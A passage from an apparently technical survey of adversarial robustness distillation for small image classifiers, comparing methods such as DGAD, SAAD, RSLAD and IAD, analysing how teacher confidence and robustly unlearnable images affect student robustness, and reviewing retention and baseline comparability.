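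The pretrained teachers in those comparisons were no larger than the students. PeerAiD still led on CIFAR-100 when a ResNet-18 student had a WideResNet-34-10 as its teacher or peer, scoring 26.99% under AutoAttack against 25.69% for the two-teacher method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues and 24.49% for RSLAD. The lead disappears when the other methods have a more robust teacher. In the CGARD results given earlier, RSLAD was ahead of PeerAiD on CIFAR-10 and level with it on CIFAR-100. PeerAiD trains its peer from scratch, so it can't benefit from an existing robust network.

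Whether PeerAiD is faster than IAD depends on whether a teacher is already available. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, PeerAiD took 30.5 hours, while IAD took 20.5 hours with an existing teacher and 32.2 hours including the teacher's training.

Other methods start with a pretrained robust teacher and update it. *CIARD* (2025) continues to train the teacher adversarially while the student learns. *CARD* (2026) freezes the student after it has finished training, then uses the student's outputs to refine the teacher before improving the student further.

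### Correcting the teacher's mistakes

Park and Min keep the teacher fixed and correct its labels. Their method, Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation (DGAD), builds on AdaAD, whose targets do include the teacher's mistakes on x'. It makes three changes:

- **Partition.** If the teacher misclassifies the clean image, the student trains only on that clean image, by minimising KL(T(x) || S(x)). All other images go through AdaAD's attack and loss.
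- **Label swapping.** Where the teacher's top class is wrong, DGAD exchanges its probability with that of the correct class. If the first class is correct, (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). This applies to the misclassified clean images and to any attacked images that the teacher gets wrong.
- **Consistency.** A penalty on the distance between S(x) and S(x') covers all images, so that the student doesn't treat the two groups differently.

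Park and Min tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 student and a WideResNet-34-10 teacher.

| Version | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | 86.75% | 50.06% |
| Swapping on attacked images | 87.27% | 50.13% |
| Partition | 86.92% | 50.82% |
| Partition, swapping on attacked images | 87.28% | 50.80% |
| Partition, swapping on clean images | 87.81% | 50.26% |
| Partition, both kinds of swapping, consistency | 87.58% | 50.63% |

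Swapping on attacked images directly tests the argument that the teacher is unreliable, because it removes every wrong top class from the labels on x'. It changed robust accuracy by only +0.07 points without the partition and −0.02 points with it, while clean accuracy rose somewhat. The partition alone gave the most robust student, though all these differences are under one point and some may be noise.

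The full DGAD method beats AdaAD on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, with two teachers, ResNet-18 gains 0.5 and 1.0 points under AutoAttack and MobileNetV2 gains 1.2 and 3.4. On CIFAR-100 the gains are 0.9 and 0.7 points, although RSLAD still scores higher with ResNet-18 (27.77% against 27.66%). On Tiny-ImageNet, DGAD scores 0.2 points below AdaAD. Clean accuracy rises in every case, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

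Park and Min say the partition helps because it keeps the teacher's mistakes away from the student. But an image that a large robust network misclassifies even when clean is probably also too hard for a small student to classify robustly. Lee and Chung argue that confident labels on such images do harm even when correct, so leaving the images out of the attack could help by itself. The ablation fits this explanation somewhat better, since correcting the labels of the misclassified clean images lowered robust accuracy from 50.82% to 50.26%.

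## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

Zi and colleagues found that a more robust teacher produces a more robust student only up to a point. They used RSLAD to distil six teachers into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student, best checkpoint | Student, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% | 50.65% |
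| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% | 50.61% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% | 50.29% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% | 50.50% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% | 50.04% |

The WideResNet-34-10 produced the best student. The two larger teachers were about four points more robust but produced students that were about one point less robust. Zi and colleagues called this robust saturation and attributed it to a capacity gap, where the student gets worse once the teacher becomes too complex for it to learn from. They recommended a moderately large teacher, about 4.5 times the size of the student.

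These results are weak evidence for a capacity gap. All six students are within 1.2 points of each other, and under the PGD attack from the TRADES paper, the students of WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-34-20 differ by only 0.09 points. The student's robustness also starts to fall exactly where the teachers' training method changes. The four smaller teachers were trained with TRADES, while the two largest came from another research group, so the drop could reflect how those two were trained rather than their size.

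### Fifteen teachers for one student

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* tested the capacity explanation on 15 robust networks from RobustBench. Each network was the teacher for ResNet-18 students trained on CIFAR-10 with six methods. The table shows four of the teachers, listed by first author as in RobustBench, with students trained by RSLAD. Accuracies are measured under AutoAttack. "Overfitting" is how many points of PGD-20 accuracy the student lost between its best checkpoint and the end of training. The last two columns are explained below.

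| Teacher | Architecture | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Overfitting | Adversarial variance | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 | 0.0834 | 19.9% |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 | 0.0267 | 67.7% |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 | 0.3058 | 14.9% |
| Chen | WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 | 0.0059 | 98.1% |

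Bartoldson's network is almost 17 points more robust than Chen's, but its student is eight points less robust than Chen's student. The students of Bartoldson's and Gowal's networks also did worse than a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher, which scored 46.46% in the same experiments.

Teacher size does not explain which teachers fail. Four of the 15 teachers are WideResNet-28-10s with about 36 million parameters each, and their RSLAD students range from 41.08% to 49.56%. Two other teachers are about as small as the student, leaving hardly any capacity gap, yet their students scored only 46.61% and 45.33%. Rebuffi's network has 267 million parameters and produced one of the best students.

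The teacher's robustness is also a poor predictor of student robustness, but it isn't harmful in itself. Across the 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and its students' average is about −0.33, which is weak for so few networks. The least robust teacher, at 55.54%, had some of the worst students.

### Overconfident labels

The teachers that fail give very confident outputs on the student's adversarial examples. Predictive entropy measures this:

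H(p) = −Σ_i p_i · log p_i

On most adversarial examples made against the student, Bartoldson's and Gowal's networks put nearly all the probability on the correct class, so their outputs have low entropy. An output of (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), for example, has an entropy of 0.016, compared with 0.80 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Rebuffi's and Chen's networks also tend to classify these images correctly, but with less confidence.

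As shown earlier for ARD, a very confident soft label trains the student almost exactly as a hard label would, and hard labels lead to robust overfitting. Consistent with this, the students of confident teachers in the table lost five to seven points after their best checkpoint, and the other two students lost almost nothing.

Teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* also varied the confidence of a single teacher, Rebuffi. It replaced the teacher's soft label T(x) with (1 − λ) · T(x) + λ · y, where y is the hard label. As λ was increased in steps, the students became steadily less stable, by the measure described next, and overfitted more.

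Overfitting cannot explain the original saturation result, however, because the students that Zi and colleagues trained lost at most half a point between the best checkpoint and the last, even with the largest teachers. Their one-point drop is therefore probably a different effect from the failures of Bartoldson's and Gowal's networks, and may have come from the change in training method.

### Adversarial variance

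In statistics, a model has high variance if its predictions would change a lot when trained on a different sample of data. Adversarial variance applies this idea to a student under attack. Let S_D be the student trained on a dataset D, and let x' be the adversarial example found by attacking that particular student. Let S̄ be the geometric mean of the outputs S_D(x') over many datasets, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The average loss under attack then splits into three parts:

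average of CE(S_D(x'), y) = H(y) + KL(y || S̄) + average of KL(S̄ || S_D(x'))

The first part is noise in the labels, which is zero for hard labels. The second is bias, the error of the average student. The third is adversarial variance.

Suppose there are two classes and the first is correct. Under attack, two students trained on different data output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The geometric mean of their outputs, rescaled to sum to 1, is (0.5, 0.5). The bias is the loss of that mean, 0.69, and the variance is the remaining 0.51. If both students had output (0.5, 0.5), the bias would be the same and the variance would be zero.

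To estimate the variance, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* split CIFAR-10 into two random halves, trained a student on each, attacked both, and compared their outputs with the geometric mean. It did this twice for each teacher. The estimate was about 50 times higher for Gowal's network than for Chen's. Using more repetitions or smaller subsets did not change the order of the four teachers.

Part of that difference may come from the scale of the logits. If two students each have a gap of 2 between their two logits but favour opposite classes, the variance is 0.43. Halving all the logits reduces it to 0.12 without changing either student's prediction. Students of uncertain teachers learn to be less confident, which lowers their measured variance whether or not they are more consistent. The robust accuracies and the amount of overfitting are therefore better evidence against confident labels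 than the variance is.

### Transferable adversarial samples

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* traces the confident labels to attacks that work on the student but barely affect the teacher. Let x' be an adversarial example made against the student, and let x'_T be one made from the same image against the teacher. The image counts as a transferable adversarial sample if

KL(T(x') || T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x') || T(x'_T))

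The student's attack must move the teacher's output closer to its output under a direct attack than to its clean output, but it doesn't have to fool the teacher.

For example, suppose the teacher outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) under direct attack. If the teacher outputs (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) on the student's adversarial example, the left side is 0.17 and the right side is 0.05, so the image is transferable. If it outputs (0.65, 0.25, 0.1) instead, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.28, so the image is not transferable.

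The share of transferable images correlates with the student's robustness far more strongly than the teacher's own robustness does. Across all 15 teachers, its correlation with the RSLAD student's AutoAttack accuracy is about 0.90. But measuring it requires a student that has already been distilled, so the share is easier to use for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

A second experiment tested whether these images matter during training. A student of Bartoldson's network trained on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continued on either a subset or the full set. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.00% with the 4,839 transferable images, 43.05% with the other 45,161, and 44.42% with the full set. A tenth of the images was almost as good as all of them for robustness, although clean accuracy fell from 84.28% to 80.70%. The experiment didn't include a random subset of the same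 size, so it doesn't show how much of this result is due to transferability. Discarding the other images didn't help, so the next step was to give them less weight.

### SAAD and SAAD-C

Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD) multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example:

L_SAAD = average over images of H(T(x')) · L(x, x')

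Here L is the AdaAD loss with IGDM's extra term. An image with teacher output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has about 50 times the weight of one with (0.998, 0.001, 0.001).

Entropy stands in for transferability because checking the criterion directly would require a separate attack on the teacher for every image. It is an imperfect substitute. Given one transferable image and one that isn't, the transferable one has the higher entropy 77% of the time. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* also derives a lower bound on the left side of the criterion minus the right side:

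H(T(x')) + log m

where m is the smallest probability in T(x'_T). The paper warns that this bound is of little use for overconfident teachers, because m is then tiny. In fact, it can never show that an image is transferable with any margin. With C classes, the entropy is at most log C and m is at most 1/C, so the bound is never above zero. The case for the entropy weights therefore rests on experiments.

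Images with confident labels still contain useful information about the classes, so a second version, SAAD-C, uses them to improve clean accuracy. It adds this term to the loss for each image:

β · (1 − H(T(x')) / log C) · KL(T(x) || S(x))

The factor in brackets is close to 1 for a confident teacher and 0 for a completely uncertain one. With β = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, this reduces robustness only slightly. At β = 0.3, AutoAttack accuracy with Gowal's teacher fell from 50.35% to 42.65%.

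Each pair of numbers in the next table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy. "IGDM" means AdaAD with IGDM, the strongest earlier distillation method in these tests. The Tiny-ImageNet student is a close variant of ResNet-18.

| Dataset and student | Teacher | IGDM | SAAD | SAAD-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Bartoldson | 84.75% / 44.94% | 84.27% / 50.34% | 85.54% / 50.14% |
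| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gowal | 85.67% / 44.76% | 83.69% / 50.35% | 86.39% / 49.72% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Bartoldson | 84.07% / 43.57% | 82.04% / 49.88% | 85.16% / 49.34% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | Gowal | 84.13% / 44.83% | 80.60% / 48.29% | 84.81% / 48.08% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Wang | 56.36% / 24.81% | 59.11% / 27.58% | 59.57% / 27.21% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | Wang | 57.15% / 22.52% | 57.16% / 23.42% | 57.33% / 22.69% |
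| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Chen, WideResNet-34-20 | 85.31% / 52.55% | 85.78% / 52.69% | not reported |

With the confident CIFAR-10 teachers, SAAD scores 3.5 to 6.3 points more than IGDM under AutoAttack. Its lead over TRADES is smaller, at 1.8 to 3.9 points, because TRADES, which uses no teacher, reaches about 46.5% with both students and beats IGDM. With Chen's uncertain teacher, SAAD and IGDM are almost equal, so SAAD is a safe choice for an engineer who doesn't know which kind of teacher they have. SAAD-C loses at most 0.7 points of robustness and gains up to 4.2 points of clean accuracy.

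More than half of SAAD's gain over IGDM can come from weight averaging, which SAAD uses and the baselines in the table do not. With Gowal's teacher and a ResNet-18 student, adding weight averaging raised IGDM from 44.76% to 48.18%, which cut SAAD's lead from 5.6 points to 2.2.

SAAD also does not fully prevent the damage that a confident teacher does. With Bartoldson's or Gowal's network as the teacher, its best ResNet-18 result is 50.35%, which is lower than plain RSLAD achieves with Chen's WideResNet-34-10. Wu, Wang and Chen obtained about the same result for ResNet-18 without a teacher, using the best checkpoint of TRADES.

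### Can SAAD and IAD both be right?

IAD and SAAD seem to conflict. IAD relies on the teacher most when the teacher gives the correct class a high probability on x', while SAAD gives those images the least weight. The table compares the two methods for three teacher outputs. In each, the first class is correct and IAD uses its usual setting, β = 0.1.

| Teacher's output on x' | IAD's trust weight | SAAD's weight |
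|---|---|---|
| (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), confident and right | 1.00 | 0.016 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), unsure | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), confident and wrong | 0.50 | 0.016 |

The methods differ only in how they handle the case in the first row. Both reduce the teacher's influence when it is confidently wrong, though IAD does this only by adding the student's prediction on the clean input as a second target.

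IAD's weight is meant to protect the student from wrong labels, while SAAD's is meant to protect it from labels that are right but so confident that the student overfits. One could use both, with IAD's weight determining where the target comes from and SAAD's determining how much the image counts.

Which problem matters more depends on the teacher. Bartoldson's and Gowal's networks correctly classify 98.7% and 99.4% of adversarial training images made against the student, leaving few mistakes for IAD's weight to reduce. Correcting the remaining mistakes with DGAD's label swapping lowered SAAD's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.35% to 50.07%. IAD's original experiments used weaker teachers. If such a teacher makes low-confidence predictions because it is often wrong, SAAD would give its mistakes extra weight.

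### Images that a small network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung, who also wrote *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting*, think confident but correct labels cause overfitting because of a group of training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They took each network from the epoch when its robust test accuracy peaked and attacked it on all 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD.

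All 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 images, the robustly unlearnable set. All 60 correctly classified another 21,899, which Lee and Chung call learnable. Some networks, but not all, correctly classified the rest. With other architectures, the unlearnable set had 8,979 images for MobileNetV2, 1,697 for WideResNet-28-10 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks can therefore learn most of the images that a small student can't, so most of those images are not mislabelled or too ambiguous to learn.

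The size of the set depends as much on the attack radius as on the architecture. For ResNet-18, the set shrank to 642 images at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255, and grew to 7,865 at 10/255.

If training continues past the peak, the network fits the unlearnable images anyway. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of these images to test whether the network learns anything useful from them. Standard adversarial training still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the images with shuffled labels, and robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously reduced robust test accuracy. The network therefore seems to memorise the unlearnable images without learning anything that helps on new images.

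### A two-layer model of the student

Lee and Chung prove that this kind of memorisation can ruin robustness in a simplified setting with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input X consists of P patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch carries the signal and the others contain random noise. The signal patch is

- a · y · u for a learnable image
- a · y · v for an unlearnable image

where a is the strength of the signal, and u and v are two features at right angles to each other. The student has m filters w_r, and its output simplifies to

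f(X) = Σ_r Σ_p ⟨w_r, x_p⟩³

where ⟨w_r, x_p⟩ is the response of filter r to patch p. A positive output means class +1. The filters must stay at right angles to v throughout training, so the student is blind to the signal in unlearnable images.

Both teachers classify learnable images correctly and with high confidence. On unlearnable images, the "good" teacher outputs zero, which gives each class a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher remains highly confident. The bad teacher is more capable because it can use v, and it is bad only for this student.

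Theorem 4.7 is about adversarial training with hard labels. With high probability, the student learns u, and then one of two things happens:

- If every training image is learnable, the filters' responses to noise stay as small as they were at the start, and the robust test error approaches zero.
- If a few training images are unlearnable, the student memorises the noise in at least one of them, and the robust test error is at least about one half, no better than guessing.

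Theorem 4.8 gives the same two outcomes for distillation. A student of the good teacher ends up like the first case, and a student of the bad teacher ends up like the second, even when both students train on the same images.

The proof follows the size of the updates. Let q be the teacher's probability for the correct class, or 1 for a hard label, and let s be the student's probability for that class on the attacked image. Each update changes a filter's response to a patch x_p in the direction of the correct class by an amount roughly proportional to

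(q − s) · ⟨w_r, x_p⟩²

1. **The signal grows first.** Many images share u, so a filter that responds to it even slightly gets a push in the same direction from all of them. The square makes this growth accelerate.
2. **Learnable images drop out.** Once the student has learned u, s is close to q on these images, and they cause almost no further updates.
3. **Unlearnable images keep pushing.** The student cannot see v, so s stays near 0.5. With a hard label, q − s is about 0.5 at every step. The square is never negative, so the responses to that image's noise keep growing towards the correct class until the student has memorised it.
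4. **An attacker exploits the memorised noise.** A filter that responds strongly to one noise pattern also responds to small, coordinated changes across the d numbers in a patch. On a new image, those changes can outweigh the signal from u.

The bad teacher's q is so close to 1 that its gradients differ from those of hard labels by an exponentially small amount, and steps 3 and 4 apply unchanged. With the good teacher, q is 0.5, so q − s is close to zero and there is no steady push. The guarantee for the good teacher covers only a limited number of updates, but the bad teacher's student memorises the noise in fewer.

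Lee and Chung tested the predictions on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, robust test accuracy fell for students trained with hard labels or with Gowal's network as the teacher. It stayed stable for students of Chen's network, whose robust accuracy on the training set levelled off below 100%, as expected if they were not fitting the unlearnable images.

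### How far the theorems reach

The model's student cannot detect v at all, so it can fit an unlearnable image only by memorising it. A real ResNet-18 has no such absolute limit. The unlearnable set contains images that 60 training runs failed to learn by their peak, so some of them might be learnable with a better method or more data.

During training, the attacker can only strengthen or weaken the signal in the signal patch, but at test time it can change every patch. Lee and Chung regard the easier training attack as an idealised case, and argue that a failure even there must come from the teacher's labels. But the restriction also makes failure more likely, because the student never trains against the changes to noise patches that later defeat it. Ordinary PGD attacks the whole image and would penalise some of this memorisation, but evidently doesn't prevent it, since real networks still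 fit their unlearnable images under attack.

The test error counts only learnable images. Any student in the model fails on unlearnable images, regardless of its teacher, so an error near zero does not mean the student is robust on all data.

The theorems also apply only to data with far more dimensions and far fewer unlearnable images than real datasets have. The number of dimensions, d, must be at least roughly the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2.5 billion, but a whole image has only 3,072 numbers. At most about log d training images may be unlearnable, which is about 8 when d is 3,072, whereas a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for ResNet-18. The theorems therefore show how a confident teacher can cause overfitting, but they do not predict how much robustness a real student will lose.

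In this account, the teacher's capacity matters only because it can affect how confident the teacher is about images the student cannot learn. How the teacher became confident doesn't matter, because the proof uses only its outputs on the training images. This may be why the two small teachers in the 15-teacher experiment did badly, and why an overfitted copy of the student makes a poor teacher. It is still unknown why some highly robust networks become so confident on these images while others, such as Rebuffi's, do not.

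The account also suggests that SAAD's weights are cruder than they need to be. They shrink the loss for every image with a confident label, including easy images whose labels the student can match without memorising them.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

Lee and Chung turn the theory into a test that an engineer can run before distilling anything:

1. Train one reference network with the student's architecture by standard adversarial training, and keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy.
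2. Collect the training images that it misclassifies under a ten-step PGD attack. These approximate the unlearnable set without the need for 60 networks.
3. Run each candidate teacher on attacked versions of these images and average the entropy of its outputs.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across a collection of public CIFAR-10 networks, this average correlated above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy, whether the reference network used adversarial training or TRADES. The teacher's own clean and robust accuracies were poor predictors. High entropy isn't enough, since a network that gave every class the same probability on every image would have the highest entropy, but a student would learn nothing from it. Lee and Chung considered only teachers that were more robust than the student could become on its own.

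The table shows how the choice of teacher affects a ResNet-18 at different attack radii. The number after each teacher's name is its entropy on the unlearnable set, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. The last column repeats the size of that set.

| Radius | Chen (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) | Unlearnable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% | 38 |
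| 4/255 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% | 642 |
| 6/255 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% | 2,518 |
| 8/255 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% | 5,217 |
| 10/255 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% | 7,865 |

At 2/255, almost no images are unlearnable, and the four students are within two points of each other. From 4/255 upwards, the students rank in the same order as their teachers' entropy. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the teachers' confidence starts to matter just as the unlearnable set starts to grow.

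The evidence does not fully separate the effect of a teacher's confidence on unlearnable images from the effect of its confidence in general. Chen's networks were trained on softened labels, which makes them less confident on all images, and 98% of the training images were transferable for one of them. A more direct test would be to soften a confident teacher's labels only on the unlearnable images and see whether its student becomes more robust.

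Finally, Lee and Chung compared a low-entropy and a high-entropy teacher across five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher was Gowal's WideResNet-70-16, with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy and an entropy of 0.059. The high-entropy teacher was Chen's WideResNet-34-20, with 57.71% AutoAttack accuracy and an entropy of 1.882. The table gives the ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training and, in brackets, how many percentage points its PGD-20 accuracy had fallen from its peak.

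| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% (8.04) | 49.62% (0.40) |
| IAD | 40.49% (7.62) | 48.66% (0.71) |
| RSLAD | 38.40% (7.42) | 49.86% (0.31) |
| AdaAD | 40.51% (8.03) | 52.08% (0.50) |
| IGDM | 43.91% (5.06) | 52.73% (0.71) |
| *Average* | 40.68% (7.23) | 50.59% (0.53) |

Changing the teacher moved the average by ten points, while the best and worst methods with the same teacher differed by at most 5.5 points. The worst method with the high-entropy teacher beat the best method with the low-entropy teacher.

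Early stopping would close about half of the gap between the two groups of students. Under PGD-20, they differed by 12.5 points on average at the end of training, but by only 5.8 at their respective peaks. The theorems are about memorisation late in training, so they account better for the half of the gap that overfitting adds than for the half already present at the peak.

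## How much robustness survives in small networks

Three measures describe how well robustness transfers to a student:

- Retention is the student's robust accuracy divided by the teacher's.
- Gain is the student's robust accuracy minus that of the same network after adversarial training without a teacher.
- The gap is the number of points by which the teacher is still more robust.

Retention and gain don't always rise together. In one experiment, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* used RSLAD's loss to distill a seven-layer convolutional network into another with the same architecture. The student scored 42.38% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and the teacher 42.48%. Retention was almost 100%, but the gain was slightly negative because the teacher was the same network trained adversarially. On Tiny-ImageNet, SAAD's student retained only 75% of its teacher's robustness,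 yet it scored ten points more than the same network trained with TRADES.

The table gives all three measures for pairs tested under AutoAttack at 8/255. Each gain is measured against the TRADES result for the same small network in the same paper. The Tiny-ImageNet student is a close variant of ResNet-18.

| Method | Dataset and student | Teacher / student | Retention | Gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
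| RSLAD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 53.08% / 51.49% | 97% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| RSLAD | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 53.08% / 50.17% | 95% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| RSLAD | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 30.03% / 26.70% | 89% | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 56.94% / 54.02% | 95% | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 38.83% / 30.32% | 78% | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| SAAD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 57.71% / 52.69% | 91% | 6.2 | 5.0 |
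| SAAD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 73.71% / 50.34% | 68% | 3.9 | 23.4 |
| SAAD | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 73.71% / 49.88% | 68% | 3.4 | 23.8 |
| SAAD | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 42.66% / 27.58% | 65% | 5.3 | 15.1 |
| SAAD | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 31.30% / 23.42% | 75% | 10.1 | 7.9 |

Students trained with CGARD (2026) retain 94% to 98% of their teacher's robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, about as much as RSLAD's students retain on CIFAR-10.

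A weaker teacher raises retention without making the student any more robust. When Zi and colleagues distilled each of six teachers into a ResNet-18, retention fell from 103% with the weakest teacher to 88% with the strongest, although the six students were within 1.2 points of each other in robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is therefore the better first comparison when choosing between students.

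### Why retention fell

Retention on CIFAR-10 dropped from 97% with RSLAD in 2021 to 68% with SAAD using Bartoldson's network as the teacher, almost entirely because the teacher was better. If the student had stayed at 51.49% while the teacher improved from 53.08% to 73.71%, retention would still have dropped to 70%.

Teachers improved because they became larger and trained on more data. Bartoldson's network has 366 million parameters, eight times as many as the WideResNet-34-10 that taught RSLAD's students. SAAD's CIFAR-100 teacher trained on 50 million synthetic images, according to RobustBench. But the students were still ResNet-18s and MobileNetV2s, trained on the original images with only random crops and flips.

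Network size probably explains less than half of the 23-point gap on CIFAR-10. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list three networks from a 2021 paper on training with generated images. A variant of ResNet-18 scores 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scores 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 scores 66.10%. With similar data and training, the largest network is 7.6 points ahead of the smallest.

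SAAD's low figures also reflect the choice of teachers. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* uses teachers chosen because earlier methods learn badly from them. With Chen's WideResNet-34-20, which is easier to learn from, SAAD's retention is 91%.

### How comparable are the baselines?

A student's gain over the baseline depends on how well the researchers trained that baseline. For a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy ranges from 46.46% to 50.10% in the papers discussed so far. Against the highest of these baselines, the student that SAAD distilled from Bartoldson's network would have gained 0.2 points instead of 3.9.

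The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Zi and colleagues reported 49.23% for this baseline after 100 epochs of training, and *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* reported 46.46% after 200. Zi and colleagues also ran their baselines for 300 epochs, which helps show how much the length of training matters.

| Training | 100 epochs, best / last | 300 epochs, best / last | *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting*, 200 epochs |
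|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.23% / 49.27% | 49.50% / 47.59% | 46.46% |
| Adversarial training | 45.83% / 43.64% | 44.73% / 40.99% | 40.85% |

The 200-epoch results appear to come from the end of training, since the adversarial training result is almost the same as that of the last checkpoint in the 300-epoch run. Longer training and a late checkpoint therefore account for nearly all of the five-point difference between the two papers' adversarial training results.

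For TRADES, a longer run and the use of the last checkpoint together lower robustness to 47.59%, which accounts for 1.6 of the 2.8 points, though neither lowers it alone. The other 1.1 points must come from the rest of the training recipe or from chance. The 200-epoch recipe leaves more time for robust overfitting because it continues for 100 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, compared with 85 in RSLAD's 300-epoch schedule. Chance could also contribute, because the 46.46% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.57 points.

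The choice of checkpoint also affects how much distillation seems to help. When both methods train for 300 epochs, RSLAD leads TRADES by 2.0 points at the best checkpoint and by 3.7 at the last. Part of the larger lead comes from reduced overfitting, which early stopping also provides without a teacher.

### PGD, AutoAttack and black-box attacks

Students appear to retain more of their teachers' robustness under PGD than under AutoAttack, because PGD overestimates the robustness of students more than that of teachers. In Zi and colleagues' results, RSLAD's ResNet-18 student retains 99% of its teacher's robustness under PGD and 97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 94% and 89% on CIFAR-100. The earlier retention figures of 89% and 97% for the original ARD students were measured with PGD-20, so they are not directly comparable with the AutoAttack results.

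The choice of attack can change which method looks better. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, compared ARD with plain adversarial training for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ARD had higher accuracy under PGD-20 (50.71% versus 49.68%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (45.78% versus 46.63%). The teacher was a ResNet-56, which in its usual form has fewer than a million parameters, so it may have been smaller than the student. Their method, which uses a different training attack and also uses the teacher's outputs for attacked images, reached 47.75% under AutoAttack.

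Black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the network's weights, are another check for gradient masking. They do not use the network's own gradients, so if one succeeds more often than PGD, that suggests masking.

Distilled students show no such sign. RSLAD's ResNet-18 student scored 64.11% on adversarial examples made with PGD against a separate robust ResNet-50 and 57.90% under Square Attack, both higher than its 55.94% under PGD and 51.49% under AutoAttack. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* reports that SAAD's student of Gowal's network scored between 55.47% and 60.00% under three black-box attacks, compared with 52.89% under PGD and 50.35% under AutoAttack. These checks add little to AutoAttack, which already includes Square Attack.

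Students are less robust outside the conditions of the standard test. The same SAAD student had 35.36% robust accuracy on images from shifted distributions, such as noisy or blurred ones. It scored 27.19% under six types of attack unseen in training, including larger perturbations. AdaAD with IGDM scored 30.40% and 24.83% on the same two tests.

### Small networks trained on generated images

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues maintain, listed 75 robust CIFAR-10 networks in May 2026. The best network of ResNet-18's size ranked 36th with 58.50% robust accuracy, 15 points behind Bartoldson's network in first place. The five best networks of this size all used extra training images, and four of them used images from generative models. The sixth scored 52.48%. None of these small networks comes from the distillation methods described here, and the collection has no MobileNetV2.

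Most distilled ResNet-18s also score well below 58.50%. AdaAD with IGDM, for example, reached 54.02%. The exception is AdvFunMatch, which reached 58.30% after 1,000 epochs with strong data augmentation. Its teacher had trained on generated images, so the student may have benefited from them indirectly.

A lack of data may limit students as much as their size does. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting* used the 58.50% network to teach a ResNet-18 of about the same size, which trained only on the original images. The best of six distillation methods reached 50.46%. A capacity gap cannot explain this eight-point drop, but the teacher's confident labels or a shorter training schedule might.

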